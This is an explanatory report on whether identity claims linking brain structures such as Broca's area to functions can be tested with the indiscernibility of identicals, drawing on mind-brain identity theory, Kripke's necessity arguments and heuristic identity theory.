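# Identifying structures with functions: can the indiscernibility of identicals test such claims?

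## What is claimed when a structure is identified with a function?

Broca's area is a region in the lower rear part of the left frontal lobe, and neurologists have linked it with speech since the 1860s. The traditional claim is that Broca's area is the seat of articulate speech. Biologists and neuroscientists make many claims of this form. Each combines a description of where something lies and what it is made of with a description of what it does, and the wording often suggests that both descriptions refer to one thing. If they do, whatever is true of the thing under one description must be true of it under the other, a principle that philosophers call the indiscernibility of identicals. Applying the principle requires knowing which two things a claim equates, and the phrase "the seat of articulate speech" does not make that clear.

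The French surgeon Paul Broca put the claim to the Anatomical Society of Paris in 1861. His evidence came from a dying patient, Leborgne, who for twenty-one years had answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne understood almost everything people said to him, moved his tongue freely and could show on his fingers how many years he had spent in the hospice. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of the brain. The rear half of the third frontal convolution, one of the folds of the brain's surface, was gone, and Broca judged that the disease had probably started there. That November he presented a second patient, Lelong, with damage in the same place (Hektoen International, 2021).

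Broca worded his claims about speech carefully, and they differ in kind. He wrote that Leborgne's loss of speech was the consequence of damage to the frontal lobe, which is a claim about causes. He wrote that the faculty of speech possibly "resides" in the second or third convolution, which is a claim about location. Hektoen International also quotes him as writing that the integrity of the third convolution "seems indispensable" to articulate language. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because a part can be indispensable to a function that happens elsewhere, as a fuse is to a lamp. None of these sentences equates the region with anything. Someone who calls Broca's area "the speech centre" may mean any of them, or may mean that the region is identical to the thing that produces speech.

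### Structural and functional descriptions

A *structural description* picks out a part by its location, material, anatomy or connections. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, describe Broca's area in the usual way, as Brodmann areas 44 and 45, in the rear half of the left inferior frontal gyrus (the modern name for Broca's third convolution). The numbers come from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who distinguished areas of the cortex by the thickness of their cell layers and the types of neuron in them. The description does not mention speech, so the claim that Broca's area produces speech can be tested. If "Broca's area" meant whatever part of the cortex produces speech, that claim could not be wrong, and no autopsy would bear on it. In practice, the name is not always used this way. Hagoort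 (2006), in *On Broca, Brain, and Binding*, complains that it covers a family of concepts that are only loosely connected.

A *functional description* picks out a part or a process by what it does or computes. Broca defined the functional half of his claim more carefully than later summaries suggest. He was writing about the faculty that coordinates the movements proper to articulate speech, which his patients had lost. They kept their memory for words, the working of the muscles of the mouth, and language in general, which he defined as the ability to establish a constant relation between ideas and signs. He did not know whether the lost faculty was a memory for the movements that make up words, which he thought more likely, or a special case of muscular coordination. Two people could therefore agree about every detail of Leborgne's damaged tissue and still link it with different functions.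 Broca thought that the analysis of functions had to come before the search for their organs, and that the poor state of this analysis was the greatest obstacle to progress.

The idea of a *mechanism* combines both kinds of description. A mechanism consists of parts and their operations, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several philosophers' definitions, most of which share this core. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts include the sun, the Earth's surface and certain gases. The sun radiates energy, the surface sends some of it back as infrared, the gases absorb the infrared, and the atmosphere warms. A jigsaw puzzle is not a mechanism, because its parts have a definite arrangement but do not act on one another. Every working part of a mechanism has a structural description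 and a functional one, so one can ask whether a given structural description and a given functional description describe the same part.

### Identity, likeness, and the difference between a case and a kind

"The same" can mean either alike or one and the same thing. Two copies of a newspaper are alike, but there are two of them. The morning star and the evening star are one object, the planet Venus, which people named twice. In this report, *identity* always has the second meaning.

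J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, called this "strict" identity. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Polger lists some weaker claims that "sensations are brain processes" could express but that Smart did not intend: that sensations have brain processes as parts, that the two merely occupy the same place at the same time, or that one continues the other, as adjacent stretches of a longer process do.

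Identity claims also differ in generality. Philosophers distinguish a *token*, which is a single thing or event, from a *type*, which is a kind. When Leborgne replied "tan, tan" to Broca's questions, he uttered two tokens of one type of syllable. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, apply the distinction to pain. A claim of token identity might be that the pain Jones now feels in her right arm is a particular event in her brain. The corresponding claim about types is that being a pain is the same property as being a certain sort of neural activity. The claim about types implies the claim about Jones and similar claims about everyone else who is in pain. Those token claims do not imply the claim about types, because each pain could be a brain event even if these events shared no neural property that distinguished them from other brain events, a point that the Internet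 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* credits to Jerry Fodor.

### Three readings of an identity claim

Taken literally, "the region is the function" is a category mistake rather than a false statement, like "the kettle is the boiling". A brain region is an object. Broca weighed Leborgne's brain (987 grams), put it in alcohol and deposited it in a museum. A function, in the sense that matters here, is something a part does, such as coordinating speech. It starts and stops, goes quickly or slowly, and succeeds or fails. Treating the function as an ability, which is what Broca meant by a faculty, doesn't solve the problem. An ability differs from a performance, since a sleeping person has the ability to speak without exercising it, but it isn't an object either. To repair the claim, one has to equate things of the same sort, and there are three useful ways to do so.

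A claim of *part identity* has an object on each side, as in "the part with this structure is the part that performs this operation". For Broca's area, the claim would be that areas 44 and 45 on the left are the part of the brain that coordinates the movements of speech. This claim is sensible, but it could be false, because a different part may turn out to perform the operation. PsyPost's *Your brain sequences speech in a place scientists long overlooked* reports that a patient of the neurosurgeon Edward Chang lost the ability to coordinate speech movements after an operation on the middle precentral gyrus, a neighbouring region, while patients whose operations involved Broca's area did not. One surgical case is thin evidence, though Chang and his student Jessie Liu also noticed consistent speech-related activity in the neighbouring region. If they are right, Broca's area is not the part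 that puts speech movements in order. Part identity allows a part to do other things as well, just as the mayor may also be the baker.

*Process identity* puts something that happens on each side: the activity of a structure is the same process as the performing of a function. William Bechtel and Robert McCauley, two philosophers who defend such claims as working hypotheses, use this form when they write about vision. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, say that researchers at first identified visual processing in the cortex with processing in V1, the primary visual area at the back of the brain. There is processing on both sides, so the claim is well formed. (The same paper also speaks of the "locus" of visual processing, which is the language of location, and some philosophers argue that location is all such claims ever amount to.)

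A process claim must specify which activity is involved, since neurons in any region also burn sugar and repair their membranes, and neither of these is coordinating speech. Viola (2017), in *The standard ontological framework of cognitive neuroscience*, suggests that neuroscientists should shift their attention from structures to events, and identify each event by its location and the frequency of its neural oscillations. The structural side of the claim would then be an event too.

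Process claims also imply details of timing that part claims leave open. In *Redefining the role of Broca's area in speech*, Flinker, Korzeniewska and colleagues (2015) recorded directly from the cortex while people repeated words they had just heard or read. Broca's area passed activity from the temporal cortex, which represents the words, to the motor cortex, which directs the mouth, and was then surprisingly quiet during articulation. So the area's activity can hardly be the articulation of words. It could still be their preparation, but a defender of the identity would have to change the functional description to say so.

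*Type identity* is the claim that a kind of functional state or process is identical to a kind of structural state or process, in every instance. On this reading, coordinating the movements of speech is a certain kind of activity in areas 44 and 45, in everyone who speaks and on every occasion. A single person who recovered fluent speech after losing those areas, and who now coordinated it with other cortex, would refute it. That case would not refute the narrower claim that a particular burst of activity in a particular healthy brain was the preparing of a particular word.

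### Relations that are easily mistaken for identity

Much of the evidence about Broca's area concerns relations other than identity. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe, nearly all more than six months after the stroke. Earlier work had associated damage to Broca's area with lasting trouble speaking. In this group, only damage to nearby white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect regions of the cortex, predicted such trouble. Strokes tend to injure neighbouring tissue together, so damage to Broca's area had been *correlated* with the lasting impairment but seems not to have contributed to it.

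Broca's area does affect speech, and Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues do not doubt its role in healthy speakers. *Brain regions that support accurate speech production after damage to Broca's area* reports that Long and colleagues disrupted the speech of awake surgical patients by cooling one of the area's two parts. Lu and colleagues applied electrical stimulation to the brains of 598 people and found that a current in Broca's area could stop speech. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, a review that reports the stimulation result, also notes that surgeons can remove the area without causing Broca's aphasia, which it explains by other regions reorganising and compensating. These findings are evidence of *causation*, meaning that interfering with one thing changes another.

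*Localization* assigns an operation to the part in which, or by means of which, it happens. *Constitution* is the relation between a mechanism's working parts and the whole activity they make up. Speech illustrates the difference. Even if Broca's area coordinates the movements, speaking a sentence also requires finding the words, breathing out and moving the tongue, so what happens in the area could at most be one component of speaking.

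*Realization* is the relation between a function and whatever fills the role that defines it, as gears do in an old adding machine and a chip does in a new one. Memory consolidation, the process that turns events into lasting records, plainly involves changes in the brain. Gozzano and Hill ask whether consolidation is the neural process that produces those changes or is only realized by it.

| Relation | What it says | Example | Symmetrical? |
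|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A and B are one thing | The morning star is the evening star | Yes |
| Correlation | A and B tend to occur together | Damage to Broca's area and lasting speech impairment after a stroke | Yes |
| Causation | A brings about or changes B | Cooling part of Broca's area disrupts speech | No |
| Localization | Operation A takes place in part B | Some visual processing takes place in V1 | No |
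| Constitution | The operations of parts A together make up activity B | Radiating, re-radiating and absorbing energy make up the greenhouse effect | No |
| Realization | A fills the role that defines B | A set of gears realizes an adder | No |

A relation is symmetrical if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B. If the morning star is the evening star, then the evening star is the morning star, and if speech impairment correlates with damage, the damage correlates with the impairment. The other four relations have a direction. Visual processing takes place in V1, but V1 does not take place in visual processing. Causes can run both ways in a feedback loop, where A changes B and B changes A, but the first fact does not guarantee the second. Reversing a sentence is therefore a quick test of whether it could be meant as an identity claim. The test cannot distinguish identity from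 correlation, since both are symmetrical.

### The mind-brain identity theory

The modern debate about such claims began with sensations. In three papers of the 1950s, the philosophers U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed that having a sensation, such as seeing a green after-image, is a process in the brain. They did not think the two expressions had the same meaning. Place's model was the statement that lightning is a motion of electric charges, which scientists had to discover and could not have worked out from the word "lightning". He regarded the identity of sensations with brain processes as an empirical hypothesis, and preferred it to a mere correlation because it promised to explain more. Feigl started from the correlations and took the mental and physical terms to be two ways of referring to one reality, so he needed no extra laws tying sensations to the brain. According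 to Polger, Smart thought that experiments could decide whether sensations were processes in the brain or in the kidneys, but not whether they were brain processes or non-physical accompaniments of brain processes with no effects of their own. He relied on simplicity to choose between those last two. Philosophers largely abandoned the theory in the late 1960s, after Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different brains could share a mental state such as pain. It has since found new defenders, and philosophers of neuroscience now ask the same question about processes that need not feel like anything, such as the consolidation of memory.

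## When does a difference in properties refute an identity?

The first critics of Place and Smart usually looked for something true of sensations and false of brain processes, rather than arguing from experiments. A person can have a green after-image while nothing in her brain is green. If the sensation and the brain process were one thing, the critics reasoned, that thing would have to be both green and not green. This form of argument is valid, and it applies equally to claims about Broca's area. The problem is in the premises, because two descriptions of one thing can easily seem to describe two things.

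### Two principles, one name

The *indiscernibility of identicals* is the principle that if x is y, every property of x is a property of y, and the other way round. In symbols:

x = y → ∀F(Fx ↔ Fy)

Here "→" means "if ... then", "∀F" means "for every property F", and "↔" means "if and only if". Critics use the contrapositive, which must hold if the principle does:

∃F(Fx ∧ ¬Fy) → x ≠ y

If x has even one property that y lacks, x and y are two different things. A detective relies on this when she checks an alibi. If the burglar was in Leeds at midnight and the suspect was in Dover, the suspect is not the burglar, even if their shoes match.

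The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* characterises identity with two postulates: everything is identical to itself, and whatever is true of x is true of y if x is y. The symmetry of identity follows from these. Suppose x is y. Since x has the property of being identical to x, y must have it too, so y is x.

The converse principle is the *identity of indiscernibles*, that things sharing every property are one thing:

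∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y

This principle is trivially true if "being identical to x" counts as a property, since only x has it. Philosophers therefore usually restrict it to qualities such as size and material, which makes it doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a case that Max Black described in 1952, a universe containing two exactly similar spheres and nothing else. The spheres share every quality, yet there seem to be two of them.

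Some authors use "Leibniz's law" for the indiscernibility of identicals and others use it for the converse, the identity of indiscernibles, as Simons (1998) points out in *Identity of indiscernibles*. Most philosophers accept the indiscernibility of identicals as a truth of logic, but many reject its converse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, some authors use the name for both principles together. Others use it for the rule that swapping two names of one thing never turns a true sentence into a false one. That rule is about words and has counterexamples, and several failed refutations of identity claims depend on confusing it with the indiscernibility of identicals, which is about things.

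### Why shared properties do not prove an identity

One real difference refutes an identity, but no finite list of shared properties can prove one. Two copies of a newspaper contain the same words, so someone who compared only the words would never discover that there were two copies. Comparing more properties helps only if the two things differ in one of them, and nobody can know in advance which one that would be.

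For sensations, the list of properties cannot even be made to match. Place explains why in *Identity Theories*, his later survey of the debate. Any brain process involves neurons firing at particular places in the brain, and nobody attending to an experience would think of describing it that way. This mismatch doesn't refute the identity, because an experience can have properties that the person having it knows nothing about. For instance, someone's pain may come from an internal injury they don't know about. Place concluded that philosophers could never establish the identity by comparing properties, which is why they have mostly used such comparisons against it.

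A perfect correlation doesn't prove an identity. The psychologist Edwin Boring, who proposed an identity theory in 1933, held that two events are one if they always occur at the same time and in the same place. But much weaker correlations can also be systematic. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* gives the example of the tides and the stages of the moon. Nobody mistakes a record of tide levels for a record of the moon's stages. The difference in location is enough to show that the two are distinct, since the water is on Earth and the moon is not.

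### Knowing a thing under one description

In an old puzzle, a man knows who his father is but not who the masked man in front of him is. He concludes that the masked man is not his father. Both premises can be true even if the masked man is his father. He has compared two states of his own knowledge, and whether he knows who someone is depends on how he thinks of that person.

Philosophers call a sentence frame an *opaque context* if swapping two names for the same thing within it can change whether the sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. It is natural to say that she does not believe that her colleague Clark Kent can fly, although Clark Kent is Superman. This difference in her beliefs is not evidence that Superman and Clark Kent are two different men.

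The first objection Smart answers in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) is that aches cannot be brain processes, because an illiterate peasant can talk perfectly well about his aches while knowing nothing of neurophysiology. He might even believe, as Aristotle did, that the brain is an organ for cooling the body. Smart replies with a nation of "slug-abeds" who never get up early enough to see the morning star. When they talk about the evening star, they are still talking about the planet that early risers call the morning star.

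Privacy is a harder case. In 1962 the philosopher Kurt Baier objected that each person knows her own experiences in a way no one else can, while anyone with the right instruments can observe brain processes. Smart had already answered a similar objection by distinguishing the rules for talking about experiences from the rules for talking about brains. He argued that until scientists have another way of telling what someone experiences, people normally take the speaker's word for it. That explains the speaker's authority, but it doesn't remove the apparent difference in properties. Place's survey gives a better answer, which is that special knowledge is still knowledge, and so depends on how the thing known is described. Even if James is John's brother, Joe can know that James has red hair without knowing that John's brother does. Likewise, someone can have special knowledge of her pain without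 having special knowledge of anything she would call a brain process.

For this reason the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the principle to *non-intensional* properties, those that a thing has however anyone describes it. The limit is reasonable but easy to abuse, since a defender of an identity could dismiss any awkward property as a matter of description. A fair check is to swap two names that everyone agrees belong to one thing and see whether the sentence can change from true to false. "Lois knows that Superman is in the room" can become false when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". The same swap can't make "Superman weighs ninety kilograms" false, so a difference in weight would be a real difference.

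### The phenomenological fallacy

The green after-image needs a different answer. There is no green object in front of the person who reports it or in her brain. If her report describes a green object, that object is not part of the physical world.

Place answered that someone who reports a green after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light. People first learn to use "green" for things around them, and only later use it for experiences, by this kind of comparison. Anyone who takes the report to describe a green object commits what Place called the *phenomenological fallacy*, the mistake of treating a description of how things look, sound or feel as a description of real objects on a kind of inner cinema screen. A brain process can be the sort of experience she reports without being green.

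Smart made the same point by stating the theory more carefully. He equated the brain process with *having* the after-image, not with the after-image itself, and having an orange after-image is not itself orange. Boring could not use this defence because he combined his identity theory with the view that experiences themselves have colours, pitches and smells. Place points out in his survey that together these views would make some brain events literally green, high-pitched or putrid.

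The fallacy can occur wherever one thing represents another. Neurons can detect vertical lines without being arranged vertically, so a different arrangement is no evidence that they don't detect such lines.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection from colour and location unresolved despite this answer. Place and Smart can explain why no green object exists, but a critic may reply that seeing green has a quality of its own, which a description of neurons leaves out.

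### Predicates that sound senseless

A movement of molecules in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, but it seems to make no sense to say that the experience of seeing yellow is circular. Smart replied that nobody has yet given such talk a meaning, and that people could agree to give it one if they came to accept the identity. In his survey, Place added that describing light as waves, or differences of colour as differences of wavelength, must once have sounded just as odd, until people got used to it.

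Place thought this excuse works in only one direction. A scientific account of something should mention properties that the everyday description omits, so it is no surprise that those properties sound strange when applied to an experience. But the account also has to explain everything in the everyday description. If some property of the experience still makes no sense when applied to the brain process, the natural conclusion is that the account is wrong or incomplete.

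A claim can also sound odd because it makes a category mistake, such as equating a brain region with an activity, and then it needs restating. Thomas Nagel restated an identity claim in this way in 1965, after critics objected that brain processes have a location and sensations don't. He equated a person's *having* a sensation with her body's being in a certain state, so that both occur wherever the person is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea did not attract opponents.

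Pains often seem to be located outside the brain. Someone feels a pain in her toe, but the brain process is in her head. Place's survey cites phantom limbs in reply. People can feel sensations in a leg they no longer have, so "in my leg" cannot always give the place where the sensation happens. It tells the listener where the cause seems to be. The two locations don't conflict, because "in" has a different sense for each, as it does when a woman goes home in a taxi and in a flood of tears.

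### Mismatched times, mismatched grain and faulty measurements

A boy who stole apples was four feet tall, and the successful general is six feet tall. They can still be the same person, because the heights belong to different years. Smart treated such a person as a single object extended in time, with the boy and the general as different slices of it, one early and one late. A fair comparison therefore uses the same date for both, for example by asking whether the general was four feet tall at the age of ten.

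Comparing properties at the same date doesn't always settle whether two things are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a cup that loses its handle. "The truncated cup" names all of the cup except the handle. After the break, the cup and the truncated cup consist of exactly the same atoms, but they still differ in their history, because the cup once had a handle and the truncated cup never did. This difference counts against saying that the two have become one thing.

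A false difference can also come from a mismatch in *grain*, which is how finely a description sorts things into kinds. In Place's example, a cloud is from a distance a large white mass with a fleecy texture, and from inside a mist of tiny droplets. No single droplet is fleecy, but the claim equates the cloud with the whole mass of droplets. A physicist may also sort clouds into ten kinds by droplet size where a farmer recognises only one. This difference reflects how finely each of them sorts, and the physicist could use a single broad kind too.

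Finally, an apparent difference in properties may come from a measurement error. Brain scanners that track blood flow register a change some seconds after neurons become active. A researcher who mistook the scanner's timing for the neurons' timing might think that activity in the visual cortex peaks after a person has named a picture, and wrongly conclude that this activity could not be the processing of the picture.

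People's reports about themselves are measurements too. Baier asked what to say if a brain scan contradicted someone who sincerely reported a pain. Smart thought this unlikely, but suggested that even sincere reports could be mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. V. Borst saw a danger in this concession. Scientists rely on such reports to find out which brain processes go with which experiences, and they could not do so if they distrusted the reports too much.

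### The objection that worried Smart most

Smart credited Max Black with the objection he found hardest to answer. If a sensation and a brain process are one thing, people still pick that thing out in two ways, and each way must depend on some property it has. Venus, for example, has one property that marks it as the morning star and another that marks it as the evening star. But the property that marks a brain process as the sensation of a yellow flash does not seem to be one that a physiologist would mention. So even if there is only one process, it seems to have mental properties in addition to its physical ones, which would be a form of dualism about properties.

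Smart replied that reports of sensations are *topic-neutral*: they leave open what sort of thing they are about. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when she is awake, with her eyes open, and there is an orange in good light in front of her. She mentions no mental property. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when that someone is the doctor.

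The reply works only if people can report that two experiences are alike without being able to say how, and Smart was not sure they can. Smart also tried to use such formulas to remove every mention of colour, but M. C. Bradley found in 1963 that this made his account circular. Place thought the attempt unnecessary because he took colours to be ordinary physical properties of surfaces.

Many philosophers now reject the assumption behind Black's objection. According to Polger, they see no reason why every term should have conditions, fixed by logic alone, for being the thing it names. Without that assumption, the lack of a logical connection between "yellow flash" and a description of neurons is a fact about the two expressions and does not imply that there is a second set of properties.

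### Why identities are necessary

Smart also considered someone who can imagine turning to stone and still having aches and pains. He answered that he could equally imagine the evening star not being the morning star, "But it is." He took the identity of sensations and brain processes to be *contingent*, meaning that it is true but could have been false. A short proof from the indiscernibility of identicals, which Kripke (1971) made famous in *Identity and Necessity*, leads to a different conclusion. In the proof, "□" means "necessarily".

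1. If x is y, then y has every property that x has: x = y → (Fx → Fy).
2. Everything is necessarily identical to itself: □(x = x).
3. Let F be the property of being necessarily identical to x. Step 1 then becomes: x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y)).
4. Step 2 guarantees that □(x = x) is true, so it can drop out: x = y → □(x = y).

If x is y, then x is necessarily y. Kripke meant "necessarily" only in the weak sense that x is y in every possible situation in which x exists.

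A true identity statement is necessary when the expressions on both sides are rigid. Kripke called an expression a *rigid designator* if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is a description that Benjamin Franklin happens to fit and that someone else could have fitted. Franklin was both the first Postmaster General of the United States and the inventor of bifocals, but Kripke agreed that one man might have taken the post while another, or nobody, invented the spectacles. This is consistent with the proof that identity is necessary, because the proof concerns the man, who could not have failed to be himself.

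Claims about the functions of brain regions often resemble the claim about bifocals. "The part that coordinates the movements of speech" is a description, and a different part might have fitted it. So "areas 44 and 45 are the part that coordinates the movements of speech" could be true but contingent. The proof does rule out an identity that holds only temporarily. Some critics of the practice stress that an identity cannot be provisional, even though scientists can believe in one provisionally.

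Polger explains that Smart missed the point because the early identity theorists assumed that anyone could discover a necessary truth by reflection alone. Since nobody could discover the workings of the brain that way, they took the identity to be contingent. Kripke separated the question of whether a truth is necessary from the question of how we discover it. Astronomers needed observations to discover that the evening star is the morning star, but that identity is still necessary.

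### Kripke's argument about pain

This gave identity theorists a better answer to the man who imagined turning to stone, but it also exposed them to a new attack. If pain and a brain process are one thing, neither can exist without the other. So if it is even possible for one to exist without the other, they differ in their properties, and that is enough to refute the identity.

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, used the stock example of pain and the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. He took both "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" to be rigid designators, so if the two are identical, neither could occur without the other. Yet it seems possible for either to occur alone, and the identity theorist has to show that this appearance is an illusion.

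Heat is the motion of molecules, but it seems that it could have turned out to be something else. Kripke explained this appearance as an illusion. He argued that there could have been creatures who do not feel molecular motion as heat, or who get the same feeling from something else. Observers detect molecular motion through the sensation of heat, and people who think they are imagining heat without molecular motion are really imagining the sensation without it.

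Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, and if nobody feels a stimulation as pain, it occurs without pain. Kripke illustrated the contrast with heat by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures feel that motion as heat is a further task. After creating C-fibres and stimulating them, God would also seem to have to make creatures feel the stimulation as pain. But if the stimulation were the pain, God would have nothing left to do.

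Kripke thought this argument weighed heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he did not present it as a proof, and he allowed that identity theorists might find an answer he had not considered.

Most physicalists reply that what people can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. Polger, who thinks the argument has been well answered, adds that it may beg the question. An identity theorist who accepts Kripke's proof already denies that C-fibre stimulation could occur without pain, so asserting that it could amounts to asserting that she is wrong. Kripke can fairly ask her why it *seems* possible, and physicalists have offered explanations other than the one that works for heat. One is that people think of pain by having it or remembering it, and of C-fibres through what they have read in textbooks. These two ways of thinking have no logical connection, so people could imagine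 pain without C-fibre stimulation, or the reverse, even if the two were a single process.

*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* questions the comparison between heat and pain because it uses the two words unevenly. Kripke does use "heat" for a physical phenomenon, as distinct from the sensation it produces, while he uses "pain" for the sensation. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have defended a successor to the argument, which accepts that the identity might be necessary. They object that if nobody could work out this necessity from the physical facts, the physicalist is left with something close to Black's dualism of properties. Polger replies that their objection revives a demand for logical connections that philosophers had good reason to give up.

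The dispute over pain is therefore about how much weight an apparent possibility deserves, and brain research is unlikely to settle that. This dispute matters less for the functions of Broca's area or V1. Researchers recognise the coordination of speech by its effects on the mouth and voice, not by how it feels. Something could look like coordination but be a different process, just as something could feel like heat without being heat, so Kripke's contrast gives no special reason to doubt identities of this sort.

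### A procedure for the test

1. State the identity with the same sort of thing on both sides, two objects, two processes or two kinds.
2. Name a property that one side has and the other lacks, and give the evidence for each half of that statement.
3. Put the property into a sentence about something with two agreed names, and swap the names. If that can change the truth of the sentence, discard the property.
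4. Check that the property belongs to the thing itself and not to something that it represents, causes or resembles.
5. If the property sounds senseless on one side, find out whether the two sides are different sorts of thing. If they are, go back to step 1. If they aren't, the oddness alone refutes nothing.
6. Compare both sides at the same time and at the same grain, whole with whole.
7. Ask whether a fault in the instrument, or in somebody's report, could have produced the difference.
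8. If the difference remains, reject the identity as stated. If it doesn't, the identity has survived this comparison, which falls short of proving it.

The claim that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, has an object on each side. Ancient observers believed that Hesperus shone in the evening and did not believe this of Phosphorus, but step 3 removes that difference. Hesperus may look redder when it is low in the sky, but the air produces that colour (step 4). Hesperus appears after sunset and Phosphorus before sunrise, and their recorded brightness may differ, but those sightings come from different dates, and one planet can move and change in brightness between them (step 6). Seeing both at the same moment in different parts of the sky would refute the identity. No astronomer has reported this, so the test does not refute the identity. Astronomers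 also have a reason from outside the test to believe it, since a single orbit accounts for both sets of sightings.

Someone might claim that activity in Broca's area is the process of directing the mouth as it articulates a word. This claim is well formed because both sides are processes. The proposed difference is that the directing continues while the person is speaking and the activity does not. Flinker and colleagues found that the area was quiet during articulation. Whether a process is under way at a given moment does not depend on how anyone describes it, and the question makes sense for both processes. The comparison concerns the same people repeating the same words at the same moments. "Activity" has to mean task-related activity, because living neurons are never entirely silent. The researchers recorded directly from the cortex, so a delay in blood flow cannot explain the result.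 Electrodes can miss active tissue, and a defender of the identity could look for some, but without such a finding the identity fails. This refutes only the claim as stated, and researchers can use the mismatch in timing to decide what to test next.

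## Why do scientists propose identities that they expect to revise?

The philosophers who attacked Place and Smart looked for mismatched properties to refute an identity, but scientists can look for the same mismatches to find where their own descriptions are wrong or incomplete. *HIT and brain reward function* (Wright, Colombo and Beard, 2017) traces this idea to the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, who in 1976 called identity claims "probes of potentially unlimited sensitivity and depth for pinpointing sources of explanatory failures". Bechtel and McCauley later built *heuristic identity theory* on this idea. A heuristic is a method or assumption that helps people find things out but does not guarantee that they will be right.

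A claim that two things are identical is a better research tool than a claim that they are alike, because any difference between them counts against it. Suppose two witnesses disagree about whether a man limped. If they saw the same man at the same moment, at least one of them is mistaken, and the police have something to investigate. If they saw two men who looked alike, both may be right. Similarly, a researcher who thinks that a brain process merely resembles a psychological process can accept any difference between them. If she thinks they are one process, she has to explain each difference or give up the claim.

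### Identities as starting points

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Causey held that scientists arrive at identities late. He thought they first collect links between the terms of two theories, such as a psychological theory and a neural one, and explain as many as they can. If they cannot explain some links, they may suppose that each of these joins two names for one thing, since nothing causes a thing to be itself. McCauley (1981), in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing*, replied that nobody can be sure a link will never be explained. He also thought Causey had the order wrong, because scientists often propose an identity early, use it to start a new line of research, and assume it is true until the evidence clearly counts against it.

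Causey valued identities because they simplify science. If two theories describe the same things, scientists need to believe in fewer things. McCauley thought this was a poor reason to accept an identity. A hypothesis that would simplify science can still be false, and someone who accepts it for its simplicity may stop looking for facts that don't fit. He thought identities should be judged by how much they help to explain. For that purpose, researchers need to compare only the causal properties that matter to the explanation, not every property of the two sides.

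Wright and colleagues find three commitments in the theory that Bechtel and McCauley developed from these beginnings:

- Identity claims are hypotheses about the world, so they are true or false and evidence can count against them.
- Scientists propose them at the outset of research, often when they know of only a few correlations.
- Scientists then use them to correct their accounts on both sides, the psychological and the neural.

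Researchers propose an identity partly to discover its errors, so they should expect the first version to be inadequate. Bechtel asks only that an oversimplified first hypothesis suggest research that can expose its faults. Wright and colleagues compare such identities to a ladder that the climber throws away. The comparison doesn't fit every case equally well, because researchers sometimes keep an identity and make it more exact.

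In *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory*, McCauley and Bechtel argue that psychology would not become dispensable even if neuroscientists could match every psychological process with a brain process. Many philosophers had assumed that it would, and disagreed only about whether the matching was possible. But an identity lets the two sciences correct each other and gives each access to the other's methods and evidence, so both have a reason to continue. Failed matching doesn't eliminate a science either. McCauley and Bechtel say that no science with its own departments and journals has disappeared in the past century and a half because its theories failed to match those of a more basic one. An identity also leaves most psychological questions open. For example, knowing which areas at the back of the brain process visual information does little to settle how a typist combines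 sight and touch.

### Carrying a property from one description to the other

The inference at the centre of the theory is short:

1. a is b.
2. a has the property F.
3. Therefore b has F.

Researchers usually know from work on a that it has F, but have not yet looked for F in b. If a and b are identical, b must also have F, so they have a reason to look. If they find it, they have learned something new about b. If they look carefully and F is missing, the identity claim and the claim that a has F cannot both be true, but researchers cannot tell from logic alone which is false.

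The claim that activity in Broca's area is the process of directing the mouth failed in this way, because the area was quiet while people were speaking. Researchers could respond in four ways:

- They could revise the account of the area's activity, for instance by finding active tissue that the electrodes had missed.
- They could revise the account of the function, and say that the area prepares the movements of speech and does not direct them as they happen.
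- They could narrow or split the identity, by assigning one stage of speaking to Broca's area and the rest to the motor cortex.
- They could drop the identity and look for the process somewhere else, such as the middle precentral gyrus.

None of these responses is automatically right, and each leads to a different prediction. If the area prepares movements, for example, its activity should vary with the word a person is about to say.

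Genetics provides an example in which most of the predictions succeeded. Bechtel describes it in the draft lecture *Mechanism and Phenomenal Experience*, drawing on work by Lindley Darden and Wimsatt. Around 1900, cytologists, who study cells, knew that chromosomes come in pairs in the cell nucleus. Biologists had also just rediscovered the work of Gregor Mendel, who had explained inheritance by paired "factors" that nobody had seen. Theodor Boveri found that sea urchin eggs fertilised by two sperm received extra chromosomes and developed abnormally. Walter Sutton, who worked on grasshoppers, concluded that different chromosomes contribute differently to development. Both men connected the chromosomes with Mendel's factors.

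At that point the descriptions of chromosomes and of the factors had only three features in common. Biologists knew three more things about chromosomes, which they now inferred about the factors, and two more things about the factors, which they inferred about chromosomes. These five inferences became research questions, and later discoveries about chromosomes or the factors led to more inferences to test. By the time many of the inferences had proved correct, almost nobody who thought that genes were material things still questioned the connection.

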